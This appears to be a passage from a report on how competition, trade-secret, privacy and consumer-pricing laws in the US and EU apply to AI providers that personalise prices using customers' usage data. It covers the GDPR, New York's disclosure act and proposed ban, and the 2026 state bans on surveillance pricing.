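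| FTC Act, Section 5 | Unlawful if the provider misled customers about its use of data | Also open to challenge as unfair competition, but untested |
| EU Article 102 | Unlawful only if the provider is dominant and the increase distorts competition | Easier to prove, but still requires dominance |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Lawful | Amazon and Microsoft may not use cloud customers' private data to compete with them, from June 2027 |
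| EU Data Act | The ban on using data against the user doesn't apply | The ban on using data against the user doesn't apply |
| UK digital markets law | Lawful unless the CMA has imposed a requirement | Lawful unless the CMA has imposed a requirement |
| Proposed neutrality rule | Unlawful without a reasonable justification | Unlawful without a reasonable justification |

To use any of the rules that could help, the start-up would first have to find out that its competitor pays less, although both contracts are probably confidential, and then show that its usage data led to the increase. Regulators can get this evidence more easily because they can demand internal documents. Meador wants the FTC to carry out more market studies, and a study of AI providers could obtain their private contracts.

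## What do privacy and pricing-disclosure laws require?

Privacy law gives the claims start-up almost no direct help against the 20% price rise it faces, because it protects people, not companies. Laws that forbid personalised prices or require sellers to disclose them mostly protect consumers. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot therefore has more legal protection against personalised prices than a firm that spends millions on tokens. The firm has to rely mainly on its contract and on confidentiality and trade secret law.

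### What protects a company's data

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has value because rivals don't know it and can't easily discover it. A company breaks the law if it uses the secret without consent despite a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive is similar.

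The start-up's system prompt should qualify as a trade secret if the start-up has kept it private and the provider has promised confidentiality. If the provider's product team copied the prompt's rules for handling claims, the start-up could ask a court to order the provider to stop and to hand over its gains from the copying. The provider's best defence would be that its team worked out the rules independently, which both laws allow. The main evidence against that defence would be access logs, which the provider holds.

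The start-up would have a weaker trade secrets claim over its request volumes. Rivals don't know them and would like to, but the start-up would have to show that the provider had a duty to limit its use of records the provider itself created, and the standard contracts leave it unclear whether such a duty exists. The case would also probably cost many times the $22,000 a year at stake.

A customer with enough bargaining power can close the gap by negotiating a contract clause that makes request volumes, timings and classifier labels confidential and lets the provider use them only to run, secure and bill for the service.

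### When a provider becomes responsible for the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It does not cover the start-up's monthly token total, but it does cover most of the text the start-up sends, because each claim names a claimant and may describe an injury.

Under the GDPR, the insurer is the controller of the claim data because it decides why and how to use the data. The start-up is a processor because it acts for the insurer, and the model provider is a sub-processor. OpenAI's data processing addendum allows for this chain and requires OpenAI to follow the customer's documented instructions. Where California's privacy act applies, the addendum also bars OpenAI from combining the data with personal data from other sources, including its own dealings with the same people, unless the act allows it.

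A processor that uses personal data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If the provider wanted to design its own claims software and searched the start-up's claims for the most common reasons for refusal, it would need its own legal basis, because no insurer had asked for the search. For medical details it would also need a special exception, such as explicit consent from the claimants, whom it has no practical way to ask. Purpose limitation would be another obstacle, because it forbids reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Fines for such breaches can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

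The GDPR protects the start-up's market indirectly, by protecting the people whose data is in its files. A company that sends engineering drawings containing no personal data does not get this protection.

Usage records can also be personal data, such as a record that a named employee sent 400 requests on Tuesday. A study the Dutch government commissioned in 2018 found that Microsoft's Office programs were sending the company detailed records of how civil servants used them. The government used the fact that these were personal data to negotiate limits that few customers could obtain. Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft could use the records to provide, improve and secure the software, but not for market research or profiling unless the government asked it to.

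#### Aggregated and anonymised data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, and it treats statistics as a compatible use of personal data, as long as nobody uses the results to make decisions about particular people. A provider could therefore study its subscribers, conclude that people who code every day tolerate higher prices, and raise the price of its coding plan for everyone. If it instead looked up which subscribers code every day and raised only their prices, it would be using their personal data again.

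A label such as "medical translation" is still personal data if the provider can link it to a freelancer's account, even if the provider has deleted the text. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that whether coded data counts as personal depends on whether the company holding it could reasonably identify the person. Later that year the European Commission proposed adding a version of this test to the GDPR. A provider that keeps both the labels and the account list would have difficulty showing that the labels are not personal data.

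### When an individual's price falls under the GDPR

When a person subscribes directly, the provider is the data controller. If it bases her renewal price on her usage data, it must tell her so and have a legal basis for it.

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the most controversial forms of online price discrimination require disclosure and the customer's prior consent, and that companies have adopted neither practice. A provider can supply a subscription without studying the subscriber's habits, so it would struggle to justify the profiling as necessary for the contract. It might instead claim a legitimate commercial interest, but it would have to weigh that against the subscriber's interests, and the subscriber could object. The Court of Justice does not appear to have settled which legal basis personalized pricing requires.

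Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents to it, or the law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

European data protection authorities have advised that a personalized price could have a significant effect on someone if, for example, it is so high that it shuts them out of a service. A provider that quoted one subscriber $200 for a plan that others get for $20 might meet that standard. A rise from $20 to $22 a month probably wouldn't.

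A provider can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a salesperson send the quote. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a willingness-to-pay score that staff almost always follow. In 2025 the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of how their data led to the result. The case concerned a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check.

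Article 22 covers a freelancer who buys API access in her own name, because she is a person. It doesn't cover the claims start-up.

### Europe's price notice

Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required sellers to tell consumers, before they buy online, if automated decision-making has personalised the price. Sellers don't have to disclose which data they used, or whether the price went up or down. The rule doesn't cover prices that change only with market demand.

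A consumer here is someone buying mainly for purposes outside their work. A person who uses a chatbot for recipes and the occasional work email would usually count. A translator who subscribes for her business would not, so she has no right to the price notice, though she still has rights under the GDPR.

The European Commission may extend these rules through a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to deal with manipulative design and unfair personalisation online. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so a new rule on personal prices is unlikely to apply before 2028.

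### Broken promises in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much depends on what a company has promised. In its 2024 post, the FTC warned AI providers to keep their commitments and cited earlier cases that show how it might treat those providers. One was against the maker of a photo app, which said the app used facial recognition only if users switched it on, though this was true only in some places. Another was against 1Health, a genetic testing company that the agency accused of changing its privacy policy without properly telling people whose data it already had. An AI provider would run a similar risk if it rewrote its terms to allow pricing based on usage data and applied them to records collected under the old terms.

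States can also challenge misleading prices without a special law. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a suit by Californian prosecutors, who alleged that people in its car parks saw lower prices than people inside its shops.

Most state consumer laws give business buyers little protection. Massachusetts is an exception, because it lets one business sue another for unfair or deceptive practices that took place mainly in the state, and recover up to triple damages if the conduct was deliberate.

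### New York's notice and the fight over it

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on November 10, 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price must display this sentence next to the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation.

The act defines personal data as any data that can reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device, which would include how many messages a subscriber sends. It exempts subscription offers priced below the subscriber's contract price, so a provider could offer a wavering subscriber her $20 plan for $12 without the notice. The provider would need the notice if it raised her renewal price to $25 because she uses the service every day.

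The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued before the act took effect, arguing that the notice violates retailers' freedom of speech. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on October 8, 2025, as Stempel reported for Reuters. He applied a lenient test from a 1985 Supreme Court case, which lets a state require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome.

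The National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) argues on appeal that the required disclosure misleads people even when it is literally true. A shopper may think that the shop used her income or health records to charge her more, when it only gave her a loyalty-club discount. The federation also objects that the judge settled disputed facts without hearing evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) lists the Chamber's brief supporting the retailers. New York defended the law in February 2026, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

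### The bans of 2026

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing introduced that year. Three states had passed broad laws by the summer, and two of those laws mainly concern food.

- Maryland bars food retailers and delivery companies from using personal data to charge someone a higher price. Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation* (2026) notes that businesses get 45 days to correct a violation, and that only the attorney general can sue.
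- New Jersey's law, signed on July 23, covers groceries. It applies to data from cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring in shops as well as to data collected online, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026).
- Connecticut has a similar ban for food, plus a wider duty to disclose online prices influenced by personal data, unless the purpose is to offer a discount. ICSC, a trade association for shopping centres, points out that Connecticut explicitly protects loyalty schemes and group discounts.

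Seattle adopted a ban in October, and New York's city council voted 44–5 for one on November 12.

New York State's One Fair Price Act, which the legislature passed in June, would matter most to AI subscribers because it covers nearly all goods and services. It would replace the notice requirement with a ban on personalized pricing. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Smalley reports that supporters worry she will weaken the bill even if she signs it.

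The New York State Senate's bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would take effect 180 days after becoming law. Penalties would rise to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. The bill would also forbid companies to collect or share personal data to help set a personalized price. If an AI assistant passed its user's boiler quote to another installer for this purpose, the assistant's operator could be liable. A company that only supplies the pricing software would be exempt unless it recklessly ignored what the seller was doing with it.

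None of this would help a business customer, because the bill defines a consumer as a natural person buying for personal, family or household use. That definition excludes even a freelancer who buys API access for work.

| Law | Private chatbot subscriber | Freelancer buying for work | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Covered | Covered | Only data about people, such as staff |
| EU price notice | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
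| FTC Act, deception | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New York notice, in force | Covered, except for prices below an existing contract | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York ban, unsigned | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Connecticut notice | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Maryland and New Jersey bans | Not covered, food only | Not covered | Not covered |

A court could still block New York's ban. On September 29, 2026, a federal judge suspended part of a separate New York law that barred landlords from following rent recommendations from software that coordinates prices. She treated the recommendations as commercial speech, though she called the decision close. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, warns that the same reasoning could apply to the One Fair Price Act.

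New York could answer that its ban regulates the prices sellers charge rather than their speech, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in a 2017 case about credit card surcharges. The restrictions on collecting and sharing data look more vulnerable, because in 2011 the Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records for marketing.

### Notice or ban

In the Dutch surveys of 2016, almost 80% agreed that online shops should have to tell customers about personalised prices, and 65% worried that they wouldn't notice price adjustments. But in a laboratory experiment published by the OECD in 2021, in which people in Ireland and Chile shopped online with and without such notices, the notices did little to help them recognise personalised prices and had no measurable effect on what they bought.

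New York requires its disclosure to appear next to the price, so shoppers are more likely to see it than a line in the terms of service. But the wording is the same whether a shopper pays $5 more or $5 less than the standard price. If most sellers with a loyalty scheme display it, shoppers will probably learn to ignore it, as they do cookie banners. Showing the standard price beside the personal one would tell them much more.

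A notice may have a bigger effect on sellers, who might drop personalized prices rather than disclose them. The retailers call the sentence New York requires "ominous-sounding" and went to court to avoid displaying it, so they evidently expect it to hurt their business.

Supporters of a ban think that knowing a price is personalized does little for a buyer who has no alternative. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that retailers can now tell when a shopper is desperate, or so loyal that discounts are unnecessary. The second point applies equally to the claims start-up.

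The main argument against a ban is that it would also stop discounts. Clark (2026) reports in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* that the Business Council of New York State has launched a six-figure campaign making this argument, and that the attorney general's office disputes the council's reading of the bill. The council was still urging a veto on December 1, according to *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto* (Bolt, 2026).

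The bill allows discounts for groups that people say they belong to, such as veterans or teachers. It also allows loyalty schemes with published terms, and discounts that depend only on what someone has bought from that seller. Everyone who meets the published conditions must get the same offer. But the bill would apparently not let a shop send someone a coupon for leaving an item in her online basket, since that isn't a purchase.

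An AI provider could offer $8 off to anyone who had cancelled in the past three months, because cancellations count as purchase history. It would have to publish that condition, though, so other subscribers could cancel to qualify. It probably couldn't offer the discount to people who had sent few messages, because messages sent under a flat fee aren't purchases.

Whether targeted discounts help or hurt buyers depends on how the seller uses them. In the earlier example with four groups of customers and a single price of $60, a private offer of $35 to the $40 group would leave those buyers $5 better off and earn the provider another $25. A ban on targeted discounts would prevent this. But if the law allowed any discount, the provider could raise its public price to $100 and send a coupon to everyone but the $100 group. That group would then lose its $40 surplus, although no buyer would pay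 more than the public price. The bill makes this harder by limiting the data a seller can use to decide who gets the coupon.

New York's ban concerns charging different prices for the same product, so it would not stop steering. An assistant could show wealthy users more expensive flights without breaking the ban, as long as each flight cost everyone the same.

A notice would probably help the claims start-up more than it would help a shopper. Companies that buy a lot of software employ people to question quotes, and a notice in the renewal offer that usage data had affected the price would give them a reason to ask for another provider's terms. None of the notice laws applies to the start-up's purchase, so it would have to ask the provider and get the answer in writing. A false answer could then be grounds for a deception claim.
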